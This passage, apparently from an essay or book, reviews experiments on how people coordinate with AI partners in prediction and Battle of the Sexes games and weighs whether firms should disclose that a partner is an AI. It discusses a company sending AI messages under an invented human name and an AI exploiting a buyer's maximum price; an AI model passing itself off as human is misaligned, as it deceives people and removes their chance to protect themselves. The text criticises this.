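*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) suggests that people respond to what an AI predicts about them. In its experiment, participants could take two boxes, or give up a guaranteed reward and take only Box B. More of them gave up the guaranteed reward when an AI had predicted their choice, and they credited the AI, but not a random generator, with the ability to predict them. Over five rounds, participants became more likely to take both boxes when the AI always predicted they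 would, but the share who took only Box B stayed about the same when the AI always predicted that choice.

This matters for the stag hunt, where a human who believes that the AI predicts her has reason to show restraint. At least some people seem to reason this way. In the experiment, people also drifted towards a pessimistic prediction, so an AI that expected distrust might cause it.

The longest direct interaction between people and a language model in these experiments lasted ten rounds, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 195 people played a prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes with GPT-4. Battle of the Sexes has the same structure as the choice between exits A and B. When both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. The options were named with neutral letters,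 and players could react to each other's earlier choices, so the game tests compromise over time, not whether people find the same option salient.

People often settle this game by taking turns. In simulations, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a program that took turns, so the two matched only half the time. GPT-4 could predict the program's next move from the fifth round onwards but didn't act on the prediction. When the researchers told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began taking turns too.

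In Akata and colleagues' experiment, people also matched GPT-4 more often and scored more points when it was instructed to predict their move before choosing its own, and they more often believed that it was human. This supports the idea that an AI coordinates better when it acts on its predictions. However, participants were told that the other player would be either a person or an artificial agent, although everyone played GPT-4, so the experiment can't show how people play when they are certain that their partner is an AI.

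### The dilemma of disclosure

If people keep to their focal points less when they know their partner is an AI, a company has a reason not to tell them. For example, a car service could send its AI's messages under the name of an invented driver, so that travellers would still wait for the car under the clock.

The label alone can make a large difference in other settings too. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 492 people held conversations online. In emotionally engaging conversations, an AI created more closeness than a human partner did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human.

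In a pure coordination game, the invented driver arguably harms nobody, because the traveller wants to be found and is found more often. But the company decides which games to treat as harmless, and the same false name would work just as well where interests conflict. In Chicken, a human can insist on her favourite outcome only if she knows that the AI predicts her. A buyer who thinks she is haggling with a man named Tom doesn't know to guard against a partner that can estimate the most she would pay. Concealing the AI takes away her chance to respond, which is often her main protection against exploitation.

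Hiding the fact that the partner is an AI may also stop working. A traveller who gets into a car with no driver learns the truth at once, and she may then doubt the next message from a real person. If enough people had that experience, even human partners would have trouble relying on the clock as a focal point.

An honest compromise is to tell people that their partner may be an AI. In the versions of the planets game where delegation was secret, participants knew this and chose as they would with a person. But people still made 59 per cent of the decisions in those versions. If nearly every partner were an AI, participants might stop choosing this way. A company that uses only driverless cars also can't truthfully say that one of its cars might have a human driver.

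People who delegate to an AI also have some reason to prefer secrecy. Participants in the experiment delegated 41 per cent of decisions when they could do so secretly and 38 per cent when the other player would know. They rated open delegation as slightly less appropriate than secret delegation, perhaps because they expected others to react badly. Dvorak and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires transparency about AI-generated content, and suggest combining transparency with measures that increase trust, such as independent testing.

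How much players lose from disclosure depends on how many people second-guess the AI. With a partner that always chose Earth, disclosure would have lowered the match rate from 69 to 60 per cent. Since a match is worth 3 units more than a mismatch, each player would have lost 0.09 × 3 = 0.27 units, out of about 4.1. That loss is small, and the human would still have done better than with another person. In the station example, disclosure lowers the match rate from 60 to 35 per cent, and the traveller would have done better meeting a friend.

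Disclosure could also cover how the AI will choose. The participants in the planets game learnt that ChatGPT would decide, but not that it would try to choose what a person would. A car service could tell travellers that the car has no driver and will look for them where a friend would. In a pure coordination game, travellers would have little reason to doubt this, and those about to walk to the loading bay would have a reason to stay under the clock. None of these experiments tested such a message, but one more version of the planets game would be enough to do so.
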